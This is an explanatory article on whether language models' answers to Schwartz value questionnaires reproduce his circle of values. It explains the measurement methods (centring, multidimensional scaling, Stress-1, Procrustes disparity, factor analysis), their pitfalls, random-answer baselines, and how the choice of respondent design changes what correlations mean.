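# Whether language model answers to value questionnaires reproduce Schwartz's circle of values

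## Schwartz's circle of values and the questionnaires that test it

The theory of basic human values, from social psychology, describes what people treat as important in life and how those priorities relate to one another. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992, and researchers have since tested it in more than 80 countries. Schwartz places a small set of values on a circle. People who prize one value tend also to prize its neighbours and to give less weight to the values on the far side. In the 2020s researchers began giving Schwartz's questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check whether their answers form the same circle. The standard for comparison is people's answers, which fit the circle well but not perfectly.

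### The ten values and their subdivisions

Schwartz defines a basic value as a desirable goal that serves as a guiding principle in a person's life across situations. This breadth distinguishes values from attitudes. Obedience, for example, can matter at school, at work and in sport, while an opinion about rising prices has a single object. A person's values are also ordered by importance, and this order affects action because most choices serve some values and conflict with others. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but go against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

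Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, because interactions and groups run smoothly only if people hold back impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, so universalism, in the last row, also neighbours self-direction, in the first. The last column shows the finer division that *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) introduced.

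| Value | Central goal | Higher-order value | Finer division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change | thought; action |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | openness to change | undivided |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | border of openness to change and self-enhancement | undivided |
| Achievement | personal success by social standards | self-enhancement | undivided |
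| Power | control over people and resources | self-enhancement | dominance; resources |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | conservation | personal; societal |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | conservation | rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | conservation | undivided |
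| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence | caring; dependability |
| Universalism | tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | self-transcendence | concern; nature; tolerance |

These rows yield 17 narrower values. The remaining two, face and humility, fill gaps between the older ones. Face, the wish to keep up one's public image and avoid humiliation, lies between power and security. Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

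The four higher-order values form two opposing pairs. Openness to change (independence and novelty) opposes conservation (order, self-restriction and preservation of the past), and self-enhancement (one's own success and dominance) opposes self-transcendence (concern for the interests of others). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the circle as a continuum in which each value shades into the next, so researchers may divide it into as many or as few parts as suits them. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) compare it to the colour circle. A study with ten values and a study with 19 therefore test the same circle at different levels of detail.

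In Schwartz's original theory, tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle, with conformity nearer the centre and tradition outside it, so treating the ten values as ten separate positions on the circle slightly simplifies the theory. Schwartz puts them in the same wedge because both have the same underlying goal, subordinating the self to expectations that others impose. Conformity concerns the expectations of people one actually deals with, such as parents, teachers and bosses, while tradition concerns religious and cultural customs, which are more abstract and less open to negotiation. Tradition's outer position means that it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side of the circle. In the 19-value version, tradition has its own place between societal security and conformity to rules.

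### The prediction, and how structure differs from ranking

Schwartz predicts that the correlation between two values falls as the distance between them around the circle grows, because people should tend to hold two values together when one action can serve both, but not when serving one means neglecting the other. Ten values on a circle are at most five steps apart. Self-direction is one step from stimulation and universalism, two from hedonism and benevolence, three from achievement and tradition, four from power and conformity, and five from security. It should therefore correlate most strongly with stimulation and universalism and least, probably negatively, with security. Schwartz (2022) calls several conflicts near-universal, including power against universalism and tradition against hedonism, and both of these pairs are five steps apart.

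Schwartz's theory predicts the order of the values around the circle but not their spacing, so the values can cluster or leave gaps, but two values in swapped positions would contradict it. The same order should appear in how the values correlate with other traits. Religiosity, for example, usually correlates most with tradition, and its correlations decline in both directions around the circle until hedonism.

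All this is a matter of value structure, the pattern of correlations across respondents. Value ranking, the order of the average scores, is something else, and a group can have the usual ranking without the usual structure. Suppose two groups of three people score three values from 1 to 6:

| Group | Person | Benevolence | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
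| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Both groups average 5 for benevolence, 4 for universalism and 2 for power, so their rankings are identical. These averages don't show how the values are related within each group. In group A, the person who cares most about friends and family also cares most about humanity at large and least about power, as the circle predicts. In group B, the person who cares most about friends and family is indifferent to everyone else and values power.

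The distinction between ranking and correlations matters because people rank the values similarly across cultures. In the cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch surveyed, benevolence, self-direction and universalism rank highest and power lowest. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) therefore test ranking and correlations separately in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, one of the main studies of language models in this field. They regard the correlations as the better sign of a coherent respondent, since a person who rates dominance highly is unlikely to rate benevolence highly too.

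### The questionnaires

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), is a list of abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", each with a short gloss. Respondents pick their most and least important values, then rate every term as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Adolescents and people with little schooling found this hard, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for them. It consists of short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" (hedonism) and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" (conformity). Respondents judge how similar each person is to them, and the questionnaire never uses the word "values".

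The current version, the PVQ-RR, has a six-point answer scale, on which 1 means that the person described is nothing like the respondent and 6 means that the two are very similar. The scale deliberately has two options for dissimilarity and four for similarity, because most people think it desirable to find values important and so tend to choose answers near the upper end, where finer distinctions are needed. Each of the 19 values has three items, each a single sentence. The older PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 cover only the ten broader values, mostly with two-sentence portraits. The European Social Survey, a large recurring survey of national populations, uses the PVQ-21, the short form.

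Schwartz compares the four questionnaires on reliability and on how often all ten values occupy distinct regions when researchers map the answers. Reliability is how closely the items for one value agree with each other, where 1 would be complete agreement.

| Questionnaire | Items | Average reliability, ten values | Samples with all ten values distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | 0.61 | 30% |
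| PVQ-40 | 40 | 0.64 | 44% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 0.57 | 79% |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 0.77 | 80% |

The PVQ-21's good results in the last column are partly due to its samples, which all had more than 1,000 respondents from relatively developed countries. Most samples for the other instruments had 150 to 300. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether items group under the values they should measure. In this analysis, the PVQ-21 distinguishes only seven of the ten values, while the PVQ-RR distinguishes all 19 of its values in 65% of samples.

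Raw answers to any of these questionnaires can distort the circle because some people tick "like me" for nearly everything and others rarely do. A generous rater scores high on both power and universalism, and with enough such raters every correlation rises until the opposition between the two values disappears. Researchers correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a respondent's average answer from each of that respondent's value scores. A centred score measures how important a value is to someone compared with that person's other values. The theory concerns this relative importance because trade-offs between values drive behaviour.

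### How closely human answers fit the circle

Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of the PVQ-RR, with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and 32 language versions. They used multidimensional scaling, which places values on a flat map so that strongly correlated values lie close together. On the map of all groups combined, the 19 values stood in the predicted order with no reversals, but values within a higher-order group bunched together. Tradition lay somewhat outside the circle, and societal security lay somewhat inside it because it correlated more with universalism than its place on the circle would suggest.

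Results for individual groups were less consistent. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the combined one, using a similarity coefficient on which 1 is a perfect match and anything above 0.90 counts as agreement. All 49 groups scored above 0.90 on the first dimension, which contrasts social and personal concerns. On the second, which roughly contrasts growth and self-protection, 40 did, and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) fell below 0.85, the threshold for clear disagreement. Agreement on this second dimension tended to be higher in more developed societies. Because each group was compared with the average of the same 49 groups, the coefficients show how similar human populations are, and only indirectly how closely each fits the theory.

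The choice of instrument also makes a large difference. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite Ronald Fischer's earlier analysis of 53 samples of teachers who had filled in the SVS. Average agreement with the overall map was 0.525 in those samples, against 0.953 for the ten-value scores of the PVQ-RR. Differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Stress-1, a common measure of fit for such maps, shows how badly the distances on the map misrepresent the data; 0 is a perfect fit. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* (Oeschger, Makarova and colleagues, 2024) reports a low value of 0.056 for the European Social Survey's representative samples of 1,523 people in Switzerland and 1,149 in the United Kingdom. The ten values formed the expected circle, although the scaling procedure started from the theoretical layout, which favours that result. *An Empirical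 Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) reports a Stress-1 of 0.23, a poor fit, for 271 psychology students at Cardiff University who answered the PVQ-RR. The fit was worse partly because the PVQ-RR's 19 values are harder to fit on a flat map than ten, but the students' benevolence and universalism values were also largely intermixed.

The clearest case of misplaced values comes from China. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The four higher-order values opposed each other as Schwartz's theory predicts. But benevolence-dependability, the value of being a trustworthy member of one's group, landed between self-enhancement and conservation, across the map from benevolence-caring, and both security values sat close to universalism. Wang and colleagues suggest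 a cultural explanation, that in China success depends on a reputation for integrity and personal safety is tied to the safety of the collective. That may well be right, but answers to the three dependability items were also inconsistent with each other (a reliability of 0.55), and noise can shift a value's position on the map. Sample size probably matters too, since the worst match with the overall Chinese map came from people aged 51 to 60, of whom there were about 90.

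A perfect circle is therefore too strict a standard for language models. A model whose answers misplace one or two values, or fail to separate two neighbouring values, fits the circle no worse than some human samples do.

### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. In these studies, the prompt contains the questionnaire's instructions and items, and the model returns a number for each item. A prompt can also include a persona, which is a description of someone for the model to play. The personas Rozen and colleagues used included names with only a title, and short profiles that gave an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby.

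Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters a model's reply. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable one, so repeated runs of the same prompt come out nearly identical. At higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often, and the runs begin to differ. Most psychological studies of language models have used a temperature of either 0 or 0.7. Temperature and personas both matter to the circle because they affect how much the answers vary, and correlations between values can be computed only when respondents differ from one another. A hundred identical answer sheets would still give a ranking of the values, but they couldn't show how the values relate to each other.

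## How circular structure is measured

To test answers against Schwartz's circle, researchers score each completed questionnaire on every value, correlate the values across questionnaires and compare the correlations with the predicted pattern. Several indices summarise this comparison, but they measure different things, so the same answers can score well on one and badly on another.

### From answers to correlations

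Rozen and colleagues take the usual first steps with the PVQ-RR. For each completed questionnaire, they average the items for each value, which gives 19 scores, and then centre the scores. With 300 questionnaires, this gives a table of 300 rows and 19 columns. Correlating each pair of columns gives 171 correlations. Ten values would give 45, and the four higher-order values would give six.

When Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, answered the bare questionnaire at temperature 0, it gave some values the same score every time, so Rozen and colleagues could not compute the correlations. Very low variation is harder to spot because the correlations can still be computed. If 299 of 300 runs give identical scores and the other gives two of the values higher scores, those two values correlate at exactly 1.

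### How centring makes correlations negative

Borg and Bardi note that Schwartz calls centring critical but has also recommended uncentred scores for multidimensional scaling, possibly because centring has little effect on the results of that method. Centring matters a great deal when researchers interpret the correlations directly. *On being better than average in values* (2026) mentions the criticism that centring makes the value scores depend on one another, and a short calculation shows how strong this dependence is.

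Suppose that k centred scores add up to zero for every respondent and that each has the same variance, σ². Their sum never changes, so its variance is zero. The variance of a sum is also the sum of all the variances and covariances. If r̄ is the average correlation between two different scores, then

kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0, and so r̄ = −1/(k − 1).

The average correlation is therefore −0.33 for four values, −0.11 for ten and −0.06 for 19. Random answers produce the same averages, so with ten values a correlation of −0.11 between power and universalism is not evidence of conflict. These averages are exact only under the stated assumptions. The PVQ-RR has three items for every value, so its centred scores add up to zero. According to *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012), the PVQ-40 has three items for power and six for universalism,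 so the sum of its centred scores differs slightly from zero.

### Correlation at each circular distance

In the simplest check, which doesn't require a map of the values, researchers group pairs of values by their distance around the circle and average the correlations at each distance. If the values form the circle, these averages should fall from neighbouring values to opposite ones.

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) applied this check to human chat logs. Their software shows people how the values they express in messages differ between relationships. Eighteen people supplied 79 logs, which the software split into 5,869 conversations. For each conversation, the language model Gemma 3 27B rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the person expressed each of the ten values, or recorded that there was no evidence. Each row of data therefore represents one conversation rather than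 one person.

The table compares their averages with two reference patterns. One is an ideal circle of ten evenly spaced values, in which the correlation between two values equals the cosine of the angle between them.

| Circular distance | Pairs | Ideal circle | Random answers, centred | Chat logs (Koo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 10 | +0.81 | −0.11 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 10 | +0.31 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
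| 3 | 10 | −0.31 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.81 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| 5 (opposites) | 5 | −1.00 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

Centring gives the ideal circle and the random answers the same overall average correlation, −0.11, but only the ideal circle concentrates the negative correlations among distant pairs. The chat-log correlations average about +0.04, so centring did not produce the negative values at the bottom of that column. The averages still decline, from +0.26 to −0.17, when Koo and colleagues remove differences in people's overall rating levels.

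The pattern is clear, but some of it may come from the rating model's knowledge of which values belong together, because the prompt defined all ten values and described the model as a specialist in Schwartz's theory. Correlations between neighbouring values also varied widely, which the averages don't show. Tradition and conformity correlated at 0.61 and self-direction and stimulation at 0.50, while the six weakest of the ten neighbouring pairs averaged only about 0.1. The model found evidence about tradition in 18% of conversations and about universalism in 21%, so correlations with those two values are based on much less data.

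Koo and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.55 (p < 0.001) between how far apart two values are on the circle and how strongly they correlate. An ordinary significance test treats the 45 pairs as independent, but they all come from the same ten values, so the p-value is probably too small. A safer test would shuffle the ten values around the circle and count how often a wrong order gives a negative correlation at least as strong. A computer can quickly check all 181,440 possible orders.

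This check shows the actual size of the correlations, which the map-based indices below often do not. However, it is not very sensitive to small errors in the order of the values. If tradition and conformity swap places, their distances to the other values change by only one step, so the five averages barely change.

### Drawing the map and computing Stress-1

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) works with distances, so researchers first convert each correlation r into one. A common formula is

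distance = √(2(1 − r)).

Values that correlate perfectly are 0 apart, uncorrelated values are 1.41 apart, and values with a correlation of −1 are 2 apart. The formula suits the theory because, if the values form an ideal circle, it gives the exact straight-line distance between them on a circle of radius 1.

An algorithm then places one point per value on a flat surface and moves the points in small steps until the distances on the map match the data as closely as it can make them. Stress-1 measures the remaining mismatch:

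Stress-1 = √( Σ(d̂ − d)² / Σd² ).

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, d̂ is the distance implied by the data after any rescaling the method allows, and each sum covers all pairs of values.

Suppose neighbouring higher-order values correlate at 0 and opposing ones at −1. The six correlations then average −0.33, as expected for four centred scores. Neighbours must be 1.41 apart and opposites 2 apart. A square with sides of 1.41 has diagonals of 2, so the map fits perfectly and Stress-1 is 0.

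Now suppose that all four values correlate at 0.8, perhaps because uncentred scores mostly reflect how generously respondents rate. All six distances should then be 0.63. Four points at equal distances form a triangular pyramid, so no flat map can fit exactly, and the best one is again a square. If its sides are 1, its diagonals are 1.41, and the best-fitting single target distance is the average of the six, 1.14. The squared errors add up to 0.229 and the squared map distances to 8, so Stress-1 is √(0.229/8), or 0.17.

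Any other shared correlation gives the same square and the same Stress-1 as 0.8, including the −0.33 of centred random answers. Answers with no structure therefore produce the same picture as answers that fit the theory perfectly, and only the Stress-1 value distinguishes them. Even that value can mislead, because 0.17 is not quite poor by the common benchmarks (0.05 for a good fit, 0.10 for a fair one and 0.20 for a poor one), which Chen and Ye (2025) use in *From Affect to Values*.

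The fit also depends on the variant of MDS. Ordinal MDS, which is popular in value research, uses only the rank order of the distances, so the map must put more strongly correlated pairs closer together but need not reflect the size of the differences. As Borg and Mair (2017) explain in *The Choice of Initial Configurations in Multidimensional Scaling*, the usual version also lets equal distances in the data become unequal on the map. Four identical correlations then fit any arrangement with a Stress-1 of 0. In real data, chance differences break the ties, and ordinal MDS gives those differences as much weight as real ones. Stress-1 values from different variants are therefore not comparable.

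Stress-1 measures how well the correlations fit on a flat surface, not whether the values are in the right order. If openness to change and self-enhancement swapped places in the perfect square, Stress-1 would still be 0, so the order must always be checked separately.

### Where the algorithm starts

The algorithm improves the map in small steps, so it can stop at an arrangement that no small step improves, even though a better one exists. Different starting positions can therefore lead to different maps of the same data. The usual default, the Torgerson start, calculates initial positions from the data. Other options are to try many random starts or to begin with the values in Schwartz's order.

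Borg and Mair show how much can depend on this choice. They mapped the ten value scores of 327 psychology students and found four slightly different maps, with Stress-1 values between 0.127 and 0.129. One matched Schwartz's order perfectly. Another swapped conformity and tradition, which contradicts the theory. In the other two, achievement had moved towards the centre. The differences in Stress-1 are far too small to decide between the maps, so the same students' scores could be taken as confirming the circle or as departing from it.

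Borg and Mair advise researchers to inspect all the well-fitting maps and choose the one that is easiest to interpret. This is reasonable when hundreds of human samples already support the circle. It is less reasonable when testing whether a new kind of respondent produces the circle at all, because choosing a map this way makes researchers more likely to find one.

Starting the algorithm from the theoretical circle biases the result even more strongly towards finding that circle. Suppose ten values have identical correlations, which contain no information about order, and their points start evenly spaced on a ring in Schwartz's sequence. Every point has the same surroundings, so the adjustments are the same for each and can only enlarge or shrink the ring. The algorithm therefore returns a perfect value circle that comes entirely from the starting positions, and the only sign of a problem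 is a Stress-1 of 0.34.

The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, a public ranking of how consistently language models play simulated persons, uses a theoretical start. It maps all 40 items of the PVQ-40 and initially gives items for the same value the same angle. It reports Stress-1, which does not measure how far the points moved from their starting positions. A low value shows that a good flat map can be reached from the theoretical one, but the items may have ended up in a different order. Schwartz and Cieciuch used the Torgerson start for their 49 cultural groups, so the theoretical order did not influence the main human benchmark in this way.

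A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis starting from several wrong orders. The data determine the order if these runs produce the same map as the theoretical start, but they provide little evidence about it if each wrong order persists with a similar Stress-1.

### Comparing a map with the human one

Only the distances between points on a map have meaning, so the whole map can be turned or shifted without changing what it shows about the values. To compare two maps, researchers use Procrustes analysis, which centres both maps, then rotates and resizes one to match the other as closely as possible, usually allowing a mirror image. The disparity is the sum of the squared distances that remain between matching points, scaled to run from 0 (identical) to 1.

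In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) subtract the disparity from 1 and call the result similarity. They also describe these scores as correlations with human data, which can be confusing because a similarity of 0.80 means a disparity of 0.20, not a correlation of 0.80 between the human and model correlations.

Unlike Stress-1, the disparity rises sharply when values are in the wrong order. It is 0.75 for a square with two neighbouring values swapped. Some studies instead report Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. One version of it compares distances between points, which are always positive, and is much less sensitive to such errors. The same swapped square scores 0.96, above the usual threshold for treating two maps as equal.

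Adjusting for size can hide the absence of any opposition between values. Suppose neighbouring higher-order values correlate at 0.9 and opposing ones at 0.8. The distances are 0.45 and 0.63, which again form an exact square, about a third as large as the ideal one. After rescaling, the disparity is 0, even though respondents who score high on self-enhancement nearly always score high on self-transcendence too.

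Centring would remove this problem because it fixes the average correlation, but a very weak pattern can still give a low disparity. For example, suppose the correlations among ten centred values run from −0.02 for neighbours to −0.20 for opposites, with the steps in between proportional to those of the ideal circle. From a Torgerson start, MDS produces an even ring in the right order, with a disparity of 0 from the ideal circle, although even neighbours are negatively correlated. Stress-1 is high in this case, at 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.34 for no pattern at all. A low disparity is therefore convincing only if Stress-1 is also low or the correlations themselves are of a plausible size.

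In a study by Chen and Ye, neither Stress-1 nor the congruence coefficient revealed that some correlations contradicted the theory. They asked 230 people in China to write about their guiding principles and the activities they wished to pursue, and scored the texts by counting words associated with each value. Stress-1 was between 0.00 and 0.08 for all their maps. For the four higher-order values, the map based on the texts had a congruence coefficient of 0.96 with the theoretical layout, compared with 0.999 for the same people's questionnaire answers. But the text scores for openness to change and conservation, which should be opposed, correlated at +0.30. Self-enhancement correlated more strongly with its supposed opposite, self-transcendence (+0.27), than with either of its neighbours (+0.23 and +0.15).

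### Confirmatory factor analysis

Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) tests whether the items justify the value scores, which all the methods so far use without testing. The researcher proposes that a few unobserved factors, here the values, explain why the items correlate. In the simplest model, each item depends on only one factor, the value it is meant to measure, and the factors may correlate. Software estimates the strength of these links and compares the correlations the model implies with the observed ones.

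Studies usually report three measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a more restricted baseline, normally one in which the items are unrelated. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, adjusted for model complexity and sample size. Cieciuch and Davidov accept a CFI above 0.90. For SRMR and RMSEA, they regard values below 0.05 as very good and values up to about 0.08 as reasonable.

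A model in which each item depends on only one value does not suit a circle. On a continuum, items for the same value sit at slightly different angles, and an item near the border with another value correlates with that value more than the other items for its own value do. Cieciuch and Davidov found an extreme example among 1,204 German and Polish students. The PVQ-40 item on equal treatment belongs to universalism, but when they allowed it to depend on benevolence as well, its link with universalism almost disappeared (0.11 in Germany and 0.08 in Poland). Schwartz and Cieciuch also expect links across the circle, because an item that expresses one value should relate negatively to the opposite value. A single model of all the values that omits these extra links can therefore fit badly because the values form the circle that the theory predicts.

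The usual remedy is to fit a separate model for each higher-order value, so that each analysis covers only one stretch of the circle. The Flowers Team call this a magnifying-glass strategy. One model, for example, tests whether the items for security, conformity and tradition form three distinct groups. Researchers must assign any value on the border between two higher-order values to one of them. Schwartz and Cieciuch assigned hedonism to openness to change, face to conservation and humility to self-transcendence, because each value's correlations were higher on that side in most cultural groups.

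Human answers do not always meet the standards. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, the self-transcendence model met all three in every group but one, where it missed the CFI standard. The self-enhancement model met the RMSEA standard in only 22 groups. It passed in every group after Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted it where necessary, for instance by allowing the errors of two similarly worded items to correlate. Such adjustments are common, but they are tailored to the particular sample and make the standards much easier to meet. Language models' answers tested without adjustments should therefore be compared with the unadjusted human result of 22 groups out of 49.

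These separate models do not test the circle, because none contains items from opposite sides of it. A population of simulated persons could therefore fit all four without reproducing the circle. For example, reversing every answer to a conservation item in data that fit Schwartz's theory, so that 6 becomes 1 and 5 becomes 2, would leave the correlations among those items and the fit of all four models unchanged. But conservation would then correlate positively with openness to change, although their opposition is the main conflict in the theory.

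Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz recount in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that many studies had confirmed the circle with a form of multidimensional scaling (MDS), while early factor analyses of the European Social Survey found that neighbouring values were hard to tell apart. These findings are compatible, because neighbouring values can appear in the right order even if the items barely separate them.

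A factor analysis can test the circle if the researcher builds the circle into the model. Strack and Dobewall did this with survey data from 33 countries. Their model divides the variation in the 21 questionnaire items into a general tendency to agree and two axes at right angles. One axis runs from growth to self-protection, and the other runs from social to personal concerns. An item's position on the two axes gives its angle on the circle.

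### What random answers score

None of these indices has a natural zero point. Random answers still produce correlations, a map and a fit value, which depend on how many values or items the researcher analyses. The table shows the results expected from many respondents whose answers contain no structure. The Stress-1 column assumes equal correlations, points evenly spaced around a ring and a version of MDS that keeps equal distances equal. The disparity column gives the average disparity between a map of randomly placed points and an evenly spaced ring, with mirror images allowed.

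| Points on the map | Average correlation after centring | Stress-1 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 higher-order values | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 10 values | −0.11 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 19 values | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 40 items | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.96 |

A fixed benchmark for Stress-1 therefore makes little sense. A value of 0.13 is close to what meaningless answers would give for four points, but it is a good result for all the items of a questionnaire. Cieciuch, Hulak and colleagues reproduce a map with that value, based on the answers of 10,439 Poles, in which only a few items fell outside their own wedge, always in the next one. Four points are also a weak test of order, because they have only three possible orders around a circle and one random map in three is therefore correct.

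Sample size matters because correlations from few respondents are unreliable. When there is no true relationship, a measured correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.14 with 50 respondents and by 0.06 with 300. An error of 0.14 is half the average correlation between neighbours in the chat logs, so with 50 respondents chance alone can move a value past its neighbour. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier team found that Chinese data fit the theory poorly in five of six samples, but well in a later sample of 10,652 students. That team suspected that the first samples had been too small. Wang and colleagues' own factor analyses also fit less well with fewer respondents. For self-transcendence, RMSEA was 0.062 in the whole sample but 0.108 in the smallest age group, people aged 51 to 60, although age itself may explain part of the difference.

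In factor analysis, larger samples can make random answers look better. If the items are unrelated, a factor model with no links between items and values reproduces their correlations almost perfectly. RMSEA is then close to 0, which counts as excellent. SRMR is too high to indicate good fit with 50 respondents, because chance correlations are large, but falls to around 0.03 with 1,000. CFI is erratic because it measures improvement over a baseline model that already fits. Good SRMR and RMSEA values are therefore meaningful only if the items are strongly linked to their factors.

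The most reliable safeguard is to put random answers through the same analysis as the model's answers, with the same number of respondents, items, centring and starting positions. The starting positions matter especially because, when the analysis starts from the theoretical positions, even random answers tend to keep some of the theoretical order, so their disparity will be well below the figures in the table. Repeating the procedure a thousand times gives the range of results due to chance, and a model's score counts as evidence for the circle only if it lies outside that range.

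Random answers are still a weak baseline, since almost any sensible respondent rates benevolence above power. A stricter baseline keeps the model's own answers but shuffles each value's scores separately among the respondents before centring. This removes only the links between values within a respondent. Each value keeps its average and spread, so the ranking of values stays the same.

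## What the correlations run over: repeated answers, models or simulated persons

Researchers calculate Stress-1, Procrustes disparity and the other indices from a table with one row per respondent, using the same method whatever the respondent is. Each row is a person in human studies, but in language model studies it may be one run of a model, a whole model or a simulated person. The same correlation means something different in each case, and much of the disagreement about whether language models reproduce Schwartz's circle comes from this difference in what the rows represent.

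### Three designs

A correlation describes how two scores vary together, so its meaning depends on why they vary. In a repeated-sampling design, one model answers the same questionnaire many times with no persona. In a cross-model design, the respondents are different models. In a persona-population design, one model answers in the role of many simulated persons, each with a different description in the prompt.

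| Design | What differs between rows | What a correlation between two values could show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | chance in the choice of each answer | whether a chance rise in one value comes with a rise or a fall in the other |
| Cross-model | training data, training methods and developers' choices | whether products that score high on one value also score high on the other |
| Persona population | the description of the person | how the model pictures the two values going together in people |

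The repeated-sampling design can show the circle only if answers within the same row can influence each other. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items into one prompt, so an early answer that happened to be high could affect later ones. If each item goes to the model in a separate request, the answers within a row are independent draws, so the true correlation between any two uncentred scores is zero and the circle can't appear, however coherent the model is.

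Small differences between prompts also affect the correlations in this design. Half of Rozen and colleagues' runs used the male version of the questionnaire and half used the female version. At temperature 0, the runs therefore produce nearly identical copies of two answer sheets. If two values each have different scores on the two sheets, they correlate at nearly +1 or −1, and the correlation reflects the effect of writing "him" or "her".

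Correlations across models have a different weakness, because models differ in ways that have little to do with values. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other topics. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores. Models high on the component agreed more readily with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less readily with socially desirable ones. Scores on the component ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and models from the same developer could be far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

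This kind of tendency could produce part of the circle. A model trained not to claim enjoyment might give low ratings to both hedonism and stimulation. These neighbouring values would then correlate across models for a reason unrelated to priorities. Centring would remove only the part of the tendency that affects all items equally. Because Plisiecki and colleagues kept one score per questionnaire, their results don't show how much the tendency matters for Schwartz's values.

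The number of models matters too, because any three respondents produce a perfect circle. Subtracting a value's average from its three scores gives an arrow in a plane, and the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Under the usual conversion of correlations into distances, all the values therefore lie exactly on a circle and Stress-1 is 0, whatever their order. With four respondents, the values lie on a sphere. A good fit from a handful of models is therefore weak evidence for Schwartz's circle, and most of the evidence has to come from the order of the values.

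The persona-population design comes closest to a human survey, but the researcher chooses the personas. If they differ only in ways the model does not connect with power or universalism, its answers about those values will vary little. Prompt wording can also affect answers more than the personas do. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small open models on two personality questionnaires. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the answer-option symbols. For a substantial share of items, these changes in wording and symbols accounted for more of the explained variation in answers than the personas did.

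If the wording is the same for every persona, it adds no variation and cannot create correlations by itself, although another wording might produce different correlations. Wording that changes between personas affects the correlations directly. The largest model that Schwager and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, so wording may have less effect in leading models.

### Pooling runs from several models

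Some data sets combine two designs, for example by pooling repeated runs of several models. The law of total covariance separates the two sources of variation. If X and Y are the scores for two values and G is the group a row belongs to, here the model, then

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | G)] + Cov(E[X | G], E[Y | G]).

The first term is the average covariance within the groups, and the second is the covariance of the group means. They can have opposite signs. Suppose two models each answer three times, with these uncentred scores:

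| Model | Run | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Within each model, self-direction and security rise together, with a covariance of 0.67 and a correlation of +1. But model A averages 5 for self-direction and 2 for security, while model B averages 2 and 5, so the covariance of the means is −2.25. The pooled covariance is 0.67 − 2.25 = −1.58. Each value has a pooled variance of 2.92, so the pooled correlation is −0.54.

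Self-direction and security are opposites on the circle, so the pooled result agrees with Schwartz's theory even though the runs of each model contradict it. The sign of the pooled correlation depends on how far apart the models' averages are. If they differed by one point on each value instead of three, the correlation would be +0.45, and it would change sign at a gap of about 1.6 points.

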